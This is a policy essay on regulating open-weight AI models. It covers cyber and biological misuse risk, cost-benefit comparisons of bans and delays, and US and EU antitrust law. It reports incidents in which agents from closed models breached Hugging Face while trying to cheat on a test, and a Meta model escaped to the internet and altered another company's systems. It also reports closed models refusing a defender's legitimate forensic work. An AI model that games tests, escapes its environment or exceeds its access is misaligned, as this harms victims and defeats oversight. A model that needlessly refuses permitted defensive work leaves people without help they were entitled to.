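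AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. The evidence since then is mixed. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in tests run by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, which included 41 flaws found in part of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that K3 still beat GLM-5.2, and that K3's safeguards did not interfere. But if the developer cited by the House Homeland Security Committee was right about Z.ai's newest model in September, an open model took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. That claim comes from a single company, and a public test like AISI's would be stronger evidence.

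Weak safeguards are partly the developer's choice. One evaluation found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models in ability but much further behind in safety (reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Better refusals would stop careless users and some criminals who make little effort, and a law could require them of both open and closed developers.

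*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) proposes that governments control specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models. This would spare most open releases, but it faces the same problem in hacking, where the capabilities needed for attack and defence overlap.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of an open model helping defenders comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of the company's computers over a weekend. The intruder was a swarm of AI agents, which left a log of more than 17,000 events.

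Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from the log. It first tried leading closed models, which required sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. No stolen credentials or other sensitive data left the company. OpenAI also says Hugging Face had begun containing and investigating the attack with open-source models by the time the two companies made contact.

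Zuckerberg cited the incident in August as a case of using open models to patch vulnerabilities. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the investigation after the break-in and doesn't say that the model repaired anything or stopped the intruder. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, but it advised other companies only to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

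A closed developer could remove some of this advantage by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. That would help a large company that had applied before an attack, but a small hospital that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night might have to wait for approval, and it would still be sending its passwords to an outside firm. Open weights would still have a defensive benefit because defenders can run the model privately.

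The attack also complicates the case for closed models, because OpenAI's unreleased and closed models carried it out while trying to cheat on a test. Keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face. But OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity in its systems, and it could not have done so if a stranger had been running a downloaded model.

Openness also helps safety researchers who don't work for a leading laboratory. Some of AISI's research requires access to a model's weights, and Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders study a model close to the best available. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could examine what the filtering had changed. Attackers can use the same access, and Bengio and colleagues warn that they may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, without making the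 repeated attempts that a closed model's provider would notice.

### Why defence is harder in biology

Amodei points out that a defence against a new biological virus takes years to develop and distribute. This is the main difference from hacking, where defenders can send a fix to millions of computers within days.

Some of the best defences against biological attacks don't require defenders to have the model. For example, Bengio and colleagues point out that companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences. A government can require these checks whether or not anyone publishes weights. A release does help biologists with ordinary research, which is valuable, but nothing in the biological evidence so far resembles Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2. Keeping dangerous virology out of an open model therefore hinders defenders less than keeping hacking out of it.

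The marginal risk procedure is also harder to follow for biological attacks. Researchers can count attacks on hospitals each year, but there is no such record for deliberate pandemics, so the estimate of existing risk is largely a judgement. Suppose the chance of a biological attack that causes $1 trillion of damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a release raises it to 2 in 10,000. The expected additional harm is $100 million a year, more than the $70 million from the additional hospital attacks. But a regulator couldn't determine from any set of laboratory questions whether the true increase was 1 in 10,000, ten times that or nothing. A model that scores five points higher than its competitors might make an attack much easier, or make no difference because the attacker still can't grow the virus.

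## Whether that risk justifies unequal treatment

Some supporters of stricter rules say that open-weight models are dangerous enough to justify them whatever happens to competition. They can mean different things by this:

- Above some level of catastrophic risk, legislators should ignore competition.
- Competition has value, but the harm from open weights outweighs it.
- Every model should meet the same standard, and it doesn't matter if open models fail it more often.

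### Ignoring competition when the danger is catastrophic

Cheaper electricity would not persuade a sensible regulator to approve a reactor that was likely to melt down. To apply the same reasoning to a model, a legislator has to believe that publishing its weights makes a catastrophe much more likely, that withholding them prevents most of that added risk, and that the harm is too large to weigh against lower prices.

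The most useful numbers concern biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. With that AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if developers had to keep frontier weights closed and guard against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen their orders and customers.

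Those precautions cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points a year. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people and each death counts as a $10 million loss, roughly the value that US agencies use, the precautions are worth $8.5 billion a year. That is less than the $25 billion that users could reportedly have saved in 2025 by switching to open models. If the epidemic killed 10 million people, the precautions would be worth $850 billion, far more than those savings. Ignoring competition is reasonable only when the difference is that large.

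The forecast also does not show how much of the protection comes from closed weights. Some could come from screening DNA orders, which does not keep any model off the market. If screening provides 80% of the protection, closing the weights is worth $1.7 billion a year.

Most of the experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. They had estimated that this ability would raise the risk of an epidemic fivefold, to 1.5%. If they were right, a closed model caused that increase. But they may have overestimated how much a good test score helps an attacker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the evidence at the time did not support the popular concerns, and called for controlled studies of how a model's help leads to physical harm.

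### One standard for every model

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that publishing weights is a business decision and should not change a developer's safety duties. He gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test because the testing company had misconfigured the system, and altered another company's systems. He sees no sense in testing that model thoroughly but exempting Muse Spark 1.2 because Meta plans to publish its weights.

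MacCarthy is right about accidents of this kind, because they can happen in the developer's own tests whether or not it later publishes the weights. Misuse is harder to judge, because "the same standard" could mean the same safeguards or the same amount of remaining danger. Open-weight developers can't use all the safeguards that closed developers can, and their models will exceed a limit on remaining danger more often. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models. But closed developers can respond when this happens, so his standard would be harder for open models to meet than it sounds. He accepts that, since he wants to ban dangerous models that fail the standard, including open ones.

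A fair measure also has to count all the harm that closed models cause. Suppose misuse of a closed model causes $10 million of expected harm a year. A 2% chance that a thief steals the weights and causes $1 billion of harm adds $20 million, and accidents in the developer's own tests add $15 million. An open version causes $60 million through misuse and the same $15 million through accidents. A regulator that counts only misuse will find the open model six times as dangerous. Counting all the harm, the open model causes $75 million and the closed model $45 million, so the open model is less than twice as dangerous.

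The attack on Hugging Face shows that these other harms are real. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the attack came from a closed developer that had deliberately reduced its model's refusals for a test, and that the developer took about ten days to identify the problem.

If the measure is fair, open models failing it more often is no more objectionable than cars with bad brakes failing inspection more often. The limit could still be unfair. In the example, a $50 million limit blocks only the open model, while an $80 million limit allows both, so closed developers would gain from the lower one. Mishcon de Reya thinks Anthropic is right to tie testing to capability and exempt smaller developers, but doesn't want AI laboratories to set the thresholds alone. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which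 campaigns against monopolies, makes a similar point in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. One check on a regulator is whether it would keep the same limit if closed models were failing instead.

### Comparing a ban, a delay and free release

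To show that a model's harm outweighs the benefits of competition, we have to estimate both. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is good at finding software flaws. Companies would save $60 million a month by using it, but additional attacks would cost $100 million a month. Security teams get early access whatever the regulator decides, and after four months they have fixed enough flaws to cut the harm to $20 million a month. After a year, a newer model makes this one obsolete.

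Delaying publication by four months prevents $400 million of harm and loses $240 million of savings, so it is $160 million better than publishing at once. Withholding the model for the other eight months would prevent only another $160 million of harm but lose another $480 million of savings. The table shows the results under other assumptions, in millions of dollars relative to a year-long ban.

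| Assumption changed | Publish at once | Delay four months | Ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 320 | 0 | Delay |
| Early harm is only $50 million a month | 360 | 320 | 0 | Publish |
| Savings are $120 million a month | 880 | 800 | 0 | Publish |
| Defences don't improve, so harm stays at $100 million | −480 | −320 | 0 | Ban |
| A foreign developer publishes an equivalent after two months | −80 | 0 | 0 | Delay or ban |
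| An equivalent is already available | 0 | 0 | 0 | No difference |

The regulator should hold the model back in any month when the additional harm exceeds the savings. The choice between a delay and a ban depends on how quickly defenders can reduce the harm. A delay makes more sense for models that are good at hacking, since companies can fix software in months. If a model really could help somebody start an epidemic, a ban makes more sense, because vaccines and other defences take years.

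The savings are harder to estimate than they seem. Part of them is money that closed developers would otherwise have earned, so a regulator that weighs everyone's income equally should use a smaller figure. But an estimate based on a single year's prices leaves out innovation. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models with the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices, and warns that bans weaken the incentive to innovate.

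To be justified, a ban on every open-weight model would have to prevent far more harm than a ban on one dangerous model, because it would also give up the benefits of all the others. The reported $25 billion in possible savings from all open models comes to about $2 billion a month. According to Uren, open models received 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026.

### How sure a regulator has to be

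AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that restrictions should rest on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. It says governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when a risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would instead require developers to provide credible evidence that safeguards can control the risks before releasing an advanced model, because waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

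Low confidence doesn't make an expected harm smaller. Suppose a regulator thinks the software model has a 50% chance of adding $200 million of harm a month all year and a 50% chance of adding none. The average is $100 million a month, so publishing at once still has an expected loss of $480 million. If a two-month test costing $5 million could show whether the model was harmless, testing it and allowing it only if it passed would be worth $295 million on average, more than either a ban or immediate release. When a test can resolve the uncertainty, it is usually better to test first.

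An AI Frontiers article notes that people wouldn't accept restrictions on groceries or electricity without compelling evidence. But a shop can recall bad food and a utility can cut the power, while nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Restrictions can also be hard to undo, since a start-up that closes during a ban may not reopen afterward. The article's claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages was more defensible in August 2025 than it is now, after models have had a year to get better at hacking.

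The two sides differ less in practice than in principle. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and document why they decided to publish. Özcan and colleagues want much the same evidence. But if the evaluation is inconclusive, AI Frontiers would generally allow publication and Özcan and colleagues would not. The better default depends on the worst plausible outcome, because society can absorb some extra hacking while it learns more, but not an epidemic.

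### Equivalent weights from abroad

A restriction in one country achieves little if people can download an equally capable model from another. MacCarthy replies that American law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people still get them. This argument is strong for crimes such as fraud, where stopping most offenders prevents most of the harm, but weaker for a deliberate epidemic, which one determined attacker might be able to start.

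Just Security concedes that export controls may work for a while but expects them to fail once developers in many countries publish and adapt models. Mishcon de Reya likewise thinks closed weights only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and wants companies to build systems that stay secure when attackers have the same tools. But the four-month delay in the example was only meant to gain time, and it was worth $160 million.

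The foreign model also has to be available now and equally dangerous. If a Chinese equivalent is four months away, an American restriction still protects people for four months, perhaps longer if the Chinese developer would have learned from the American weights. China's draft export rules would block models with strong hacking abilities, so Chinese companies may not always publish their models. MacCarthy would also make safety testing a condition of access to the American market, to give Washington more leverage with Beijing. This condition would work better on a company that sells API access than on one that only gives files away.

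Gomes makes a different objection, that restrictions push people towards foreign suppliers and unofficial copies that nobody supervises. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These figures show that people get around bans, but they don't show that a ban on dangerous weights would make criminals harder to monitor, since nobody could monitor a criminal with a private copy before the ban either. The objection is stronger for legitimate companies that move from an American host, which keeps records, to an offshore one that doesn't.

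### Concentration as a danger in itself

Advocates argue that leaving AI to a few closed companies is unsafe, partly because many users would be exposed to the same failures. If 100 hospitals use one model, a serious fault hits all of them. If they divide equally among four models, a fault in one hits only 25. But four models also create four times as many chances for a fault, so the average number of affected hospitals over time is the same. Concentration adds danger only when a failure at all 100 hospitals does more than four times the damage of a failure at 25, for example because patients can't go to another hospital.

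Protection against shared failures comes from having independent developers rather than many downloads. AI Frontiers counts 160,000 derivatives of Qwen, and all of them could inherit the same fault from Alibaba's original model.

The other part concerns power. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which people must automate their work but "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly suggests that open weights could determine whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Governments can also use a closed company's control over its models. The Commerce Department's June order took Fable 5 away from everyone, which it could not have done with a downloaded model.

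If defences don't improve, a ban beats publication by $40 million a month, or $480 million a year, before counting this risk. The ban would do more harm than good if it also created more than a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an abuse of power costing $1 trillion. A temporary ban on one model is very unlikely to create that much risk. A permanent ban on all strong open models might, although AI Frontiers and Astral Codex Ten don't estimate the probability.

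Open weights are only a partial remedy, because the public still depends on the few companies that can train strong models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* says restrictions are currently a greater risk than open models because they would harm innovation and liberty. That may be true of a broad ban, but the argument is much less convincing against a rule that stops one model after it has failed a test.

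### Can a law permit every open release?

Mowshowitz argues that no law can both guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever officials later decide, and deal with catastrophic risk. He was responding to people who admitted that the FRONTIER Act wouldn't kill open source but still objected that a regulator could change the Act's thresholds. His conclusion follows if some future model would cause a catastrophe once published and nothing outside the model would stop it.

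AI Frontiers disputes the second condition in general. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can control dangerous materials. These measures may be enough for every model that exists today. But Mowshowitz needs only one exception among all the models people might ever build, so his claim is hard to disprove.

Astral Codex Ten has a better answer because it accepts the conclusion. It expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually, but would let governments wait for the first serious harm before acting. It argues that if criminals used open models to cause billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. In biology, AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack would probably kill few people but still cause panic. The article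 makes an exception for an AI that tries to take over, since it would hide its intentions until it was ready.

The author admits that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. Suppose models take a year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. If AI-assisted attempts happen on average once every two years, the chance of at least one during that year is only 39%. With four attempts a year, it is 98%. The author thinks AI would make attempts more frequent, which is plausible but uncertain.

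Another weakness of a late ban is that it stops the next model but not those people have already downloaded. If the strongest published model is already dangerous enough for a mass attack when the warning comes, the ban is too late. The article relies partly on closed models being about six months ahead of open ones, which would show everyone what was coming. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that puts the lead at just over four months.

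So waiting for visible harm is reasonable for hacking but risky for biology. The policy also rests on the political judgement that campaigning for early restrictions would waste safety advocates' influence, a concern that a legislature has no reason to share. A legislature could permit open releases by default but specify in advance which test results would stop one, so that regulators could act before an attack.

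### Rules that exclude less

| Design | What it does for open-weight developers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Exempts weak models, however their developers release them | Certainty before training |
| Publicly funded testing | Removes most of the cost of a test | Public money |
| Staged release | Allows publication after a delay | Months of open access |
| Safe harbour for documented precautions | Reduces legal risk | Compensation for some victims |
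| Duties on hosts and deployers | Allows publication of the weights | Control of private copies |
| DNA screening | Places no duty on them | Protection outside biology |

A capability trigger would apply strict duties only to models that show a dangerous ability in tests. This suits open models better than a single rule for all of them, because they vary so much. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others. Mishcon de Reya thinks the case for restriction becomes much stronger once models consistently beat human experts at offensive hacking. But a developer may spend $100 million on training a model before learning that it can't publish it. Testers can also miss an ability that somebody later brings out by fine-tuning.

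In the United States, a power to block publication may raise a free speech problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. When the Supreme Court allowed cities to review films before release, it required quick decisions and prompt access to a court. Similar deadlines for AI models would also limit the queue that Sacks fears.

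Public funding for testing would help small developers most, though it wouldn't help those whose models fail. If 57 new models a year needed testing at $2 million each, the government would pay $114 million a year. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that Congress give the testing centre CAISI enough money to carry out its responsibilities. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, proposes that licensed private auditors enforce safety outcomes set by the government. This could add capacity faster, but developers might choose lenient auditors.

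Staged release gives defenders and other vetted users the model first. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* compares this to restricted access to medical databases and warns that it would need careful design. If a developer sends the weights to 50 organisations and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking them during the delay, the chance of a leak is about 10%, rising to 63% with 500 organisations. Access through an API avoids this risk, but a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company then has to wait for the weights. Large companies are also likely to pass the vetting before start-ups do, which would give them a head start on building products.

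A safe harbour, which protects developers from liability if they meet set conditions, could cover those that had taken the precautions AI Frontiers accepts. It wouldn't stop a dangerous release, and developers might take only the precautions the law listed, so it works best alongside a capability trigger.

Duties on hosts would cover most use of very large models but not private copies, and would raise costs for hosts that compete with closed developers. Gomes would go further and build checks into chips, for example to limit unverified training runs. He acknowledges that older chips without these checks would remain in use and that the checks could threaten civil liberties.

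Screening DNA orders is the least exclusionary option because it doesn't restrict AI developers. The Belfer Center proposes checking every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) and verifying the customer's identity. CSIS describes current screening as uneven, so there is room to improve it before anyone restricts a model. But an attacker could still order from a supplier that doesn't screen, which is a reason for most major economies to adopt the rule.

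## When antitrust law can reach the exclusion

An open-weight developer that loses its market to a safety rule may want to sue the competitors that asked for the rule. In the United States, its chances depend mostly on who made the rule. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits monopolisation. A company that proves its losses can recover three times the amount. But a legislature doesn't violate the Act by passing a law that excludes some developers, and companies may generally lobby for such a law together. They face a much greater risk of liability if they exclude a competitor themselves, for example by writing a private safety standard.

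### Laws and lobbying

Around 1950, railroads in the eastern United States were losing long-distance freight to trucks. They hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws on truck weights and taxes that would hurt truckers, and the firm disguised much of its material as the work of independent citizens. The governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier loads, and 41 truck operators and their trade association sued the railroads.

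In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the truckers, holding that a restraint resulting from valid government action does not violate the Sherman Act. It also held that competitors may jointly ask the government for such a restraint, even if their only aim is to destroy a rival. The Court reasoned that officials need information from the public, and that people with money at stake often supply much of it. The railroads' deception made no difference under the Act, and the truckers had used the same technique.

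*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) is closer to the theory of raising rivals' costs. Large coal companies and the miners' union persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to a federal power producer, which made it harder for small mines to compete. The Court protected this request from antitrust liability, but said the union would lose its own antitrust exemption if it had privately agreed with the large companies to impose their wages on other employers.

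If California had enacted SB 1047, an open-weight developer could therefore not have used antitrust law against the statute or its supporters. It could still have challenged the law on other grounds, such as free speech. Showing that a closed developer was close to the officials involved would not have rescued the antitrust claim. *Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity* (Elhauge, 1992) describes how lower courts had created exceptions for conspiracies with officials and other situations, with inconsistent results, until three Supreme Court decisions replaced them. The last of these, *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), rejected the conspiracy exception and protected a billboard company from antitrust liability after its city restricted new billboards following a competitor's arrival.

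The main exception is for a sham, meaning a petition that isn't really meant to obtain government action. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a suit against trucking companies that had allegedly agreed to fight their rivals' applications for operating rights through agencies, courts and appeals. After appeals courts disagreed about what "sham" meant, the Court set a strict test in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). A lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable person could expect to win it and the company is using the process itself, such as its cost and delay, to hurt a competitor.

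The exception could matter if Congress created an agency to approve models. A closed developer might lose its protection if it objected to every open-weight application, whatever the merits, just to keep rivals in the queue that Sacks predicts. It would not lose protection for a single plausible objection. Lying is also riskier before an agency than in a political campaign, because courts can treat deception in a formal proceeding as an abuse of the process. A false test result about a competitor's model might therefore be protected in an advertisement supporting a bill but not in a licence hearing.

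A legislature can also weaken a board's antitrust immunity by putting competitors in charge. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by active members of the market it regulates is immune only if the state supervises its decisions. The case concerned a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The same supervision requirement would apply to a state AI board run by employees of closed developers.

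### Safety standards written by competitors

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that holds electrical wires, as an alternative to steel. Caution had a scientific basis, because burning plastic might release toxic fumes in tall buildings. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses, and used walkie-talkies to direct them at the meeting. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

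In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying, because the association had no official authority and companies with a financial interest in the result had made the decision. A jury had found that Allied, the largest steel-conduit maker, acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but this did not make the company immune from antitrust liability. Allied could have lobbied governments directly or presented its evidence to a neutral panel.

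The jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, before tripling, for profits it lost because the code itself influenced buyers. It awarded nothing for profits lost because governments adopted the code. Suppose a private AI standard costs an open-weight developer $12 million in profit because banks insist on certified models, and another $18 million because states write the standard into law. If the developer wins, it can recover $36 million, triple the first loss, and nothing for the second.

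The majority admitted that the case was close to the line between politics and business. The two dissenting justices complained that lower courts would have to find that line without usable guidance. But the decision covers only people who have a financial interest and also help decide the standard, so a closed developer that only argues its case before independent experts is much safer from antitrust liability.

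A standards committee can also exclude a competitor without a vote. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. In 1971 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from it with a device that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). He and the committee's chairman drafted a letter asking whether the code allowed such a delay. The chairman then wrote the reply, in effect declaring Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to discourage customers.

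In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held the society liable, although it was a non-profit, because the chairman had appeared to speak for it. This gives standards bodies a reason to watch their committees. The Court noted that nobody in the case was defending a good-faith interpretation with reasonable health or safety support, so it did not decide how courts should treat one.

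Companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to submit competitive bids, and defended the ban in the U.S. Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to inferior engineering. In 1978, the Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and made no exception for work that affects public safety. Defendants may still argue that a rule improves competition. Closed developers could argue that a reliable safety certificate helps hospitals compare models, but not that hospitals are better off without cheap open models.

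Even a successful lawsuit may come too late. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Allied Tube*, the association had already approved plastic conduit for all buildings. Before its case went to trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit. A language model can become obsolete within a year, so an open-weight developer would need a court to suspend the restraint quickly. Without such an order, the threat of triple damages is useful mainly as a deterrent.

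### A joint campaign for a licensing law

Suppose three closed developers fund a campaign for a law requiring a licence to release any model that is good at hacking. They know open-weight models will rarely qualify. To win an antitrust case, an open-weight developer would have to prove that the campaign was a sham or that the three companies had also made a private agreement that restrained trade.

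A lobbying campaign isn't a sham if the companies behind it really want the law. They need no safety justification, and internal emails about destroying open competition would not remove their protection from antitrust liability. The lobbying against Chinese open-weight models that the New York Times attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic would be protected even if the two companies had coordinated it.

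Antitrust law can reach a private agreement even if the companies make it to influence the government. *What Encompasses Petitioning?* contrasts ordinary joint lobbying with a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who wanted the city to pay them more for representing poor defendants. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the boycott had no immunity, even though its aim was government action. If the three developers refused to supply any cloud company that hosted open models until Congress passed their law, they would be in a similar position, and an urgent safety message would not make the boycott lawful.

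### A private standard that open models cannot meet

In another case, closed developers control a consortium that certifies AI models as safe. The consortium adopts a rule that a certified developer must be able to suspend any user within an hour. An open-weight developer can't suspend someone who runs a downloaded copy. Insurers stop covering companies that use uncertified models.

The open-weight developer would rely on *Allied Tube* and would have to prove that members with a financial interest controlled the decision, that it lost customers because of the certificate itself, and that the harm to competition outweighed the benefits. Courts call this weighing the rule of reason, and they usually apply it to product standards because a good standard can help buyers and make products work together.

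The consortium's best defence would be that independent experts chose the rule on good evidence, through a procedure its members couldn't manipulate. Showing that no less restrictive rule would work as well would also help. This would be difficult if the consortium had considered only measures available to closed developers. It could instead have limited how much a model may help an attacker with $1 million to spend on modifying it. An open-weight developer can at least try to meet that limit, for example by filtering its training data. If its model still exceeds the limit because it is more dangerous, the developer will probably lose the lawsuit.

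The consortium's members would run a greater risk if they agreed not to do business with uncertified developers. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas association had refused to approve its burner and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It would be a modern equivalent if cloud companies refused to run uncertified models.

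### An agreement to deny hosting

A plaintiff would have the easiest case if competing cloud companies agreed to stop hosting open-weight models. If the companies together control computing power that the models' developers can't get elsewhere, a court may condemn the agreement without a full study of its effects. The plaintiff would still have to prove the agreement, because a cloud company acting alone is usually free to choose its customers.

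Suppose three cloud companies each earn $40 million a year by hosting open models. If one of them stops, its customers move to the other two and it loses the $40 million. If all three stop, the customers buy closed models through the same cloud companies, and each earns $55 million. Refusing the business makes sense for each company only if the others refuse it too, so a refusal by all three would be useful evidence of an agreement, especially alongside records of meetings or messages. A contract between one closed developer and one cloud company would be harder to challenge, because the two don't compete in hosting and a court would therefore apply the rule of reason.

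The cloud companies could defend a refusal that the law required, such as one needed to comply with sanctions, but an official's informal encouragement would not be a sufficient defence. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to raise petrol prices. So if the White House had asked American cloud companies in July 2026 to drop Chinese models voluntarily, an agreement among them to do so would have been legally risky.

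Accusing the excluded developer of distillation would not justify the agreement either. In a 1941 case, dress designers boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott would be unlawful even if the copying were also unlawful. A closed developer that believes a rival has stolen its work can bring its own lawsuit against that rival.

A boycott is unlikely for now, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn money from hosting open models and have signed Nvidia's letter supporting those models. The incentive could change as cloud companies invest more in closed developers. When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied more than 90 partnerships and investments involving large technology companies, it similarly feared that companies controlling essential inputs might restrict access to protect themselves from competition (Kirkwood, 2025,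 *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*).

### A ban on training rivals with a model's outputs

In the last hypothetical, one dominant developer's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs. To challenge the ban under Section 2, an open-weight developer would have to prove that the firm has monopoly power and that the ban helps it keep that power by excluding rivals. The open-weight developer could also challenge the ban under Section 1, since terms of service are an agreement with the customer, but it would still have to show harm to competition.

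Monopoly power may be hard to establish. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90% share was enough, 60 or 64% was doubtful and 33% was not enough. In Vercel's July 2026 data, Anthropic had 65% of spending but 30% of tokens, so the choice of measure could determine the result. Vercel's customers are only part of the market, and a high share proves less if customers can easily switch.

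The plaintiff would then have to show that the ban seriously weakens competition. That is difficult to show if the plaintiff can train on the outputs of Kimi K3 or another strong model instead. The case would be stronger if every leading developer imposed the same ban, but similar terms alone don't prove that the developers agreed on them.

The dominant firm has a good justification for banning large-scale copying of its model's outputs. American law rarely requires a company to help its competitors, and a developer may spend less on training if others can cheaply copy the results. The firm could add that a distilled model may reproduce dangerous abilities without the original's refusals. These arguments would not support a term forbidding customers to train a competing model on their own data, because such a term would protect the firm from competition without protecting its outputs.

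### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that restrict competition. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for violating either article. A statute such as the AI Act does not itself violate either article, but national governments must not undermine them. For example, a government may not require companies to form a cartel or hand over regulatory decisions to private firms. A national licensing law that let developers of closed models choose the licensing criteria could therefore be open to legal challenge, even though a parliament had passed it.

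European courts have been more willing than American ones to accept a public-interest defence. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU Court of Justice reviewed a Dutch bar association rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. It held that the rule restricted competition but did not break competition law, because the bar could reasonably think it necessary for the proper practice of law. The Court later applied the same approach to anti-doping rules in sport, asking whether the restriction served a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary. The American engineers might have fared better under that approach, although they would still have had to show that banning competitive bids was necessary for safety.

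A consortium of AI developers could try this defence for a safety standard, but its case would be weaker than the Dutch bar's if its members profited from the exclusion and no public authority had given it a role. In its 2023 *European Superleague* judgment, the Court also ruled out the defence for agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Companies that make such agreements can rely only on a separate exemption in Article 101. They must show that the agreement brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains.

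A dominant firm has even less room to act as a safety regulator. Hilti, which makes nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, which it said were unsafe. In 1991 an EU court said that a dominant company should not take it upon itself to remove products it considers dangerous, because public authorities exist for that purpose.

| Conduct | Likely treatment in the EU |
|---|---|
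| Joint lobbying for a licensing law | Lawful in general, but a dominant firm that misleads an agency may violate Article 102, as AstraZeneca did when it misled patent offices |
| Private safety standard | Easier to defend if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent and nobody has to comply; *Wouters* may also help |
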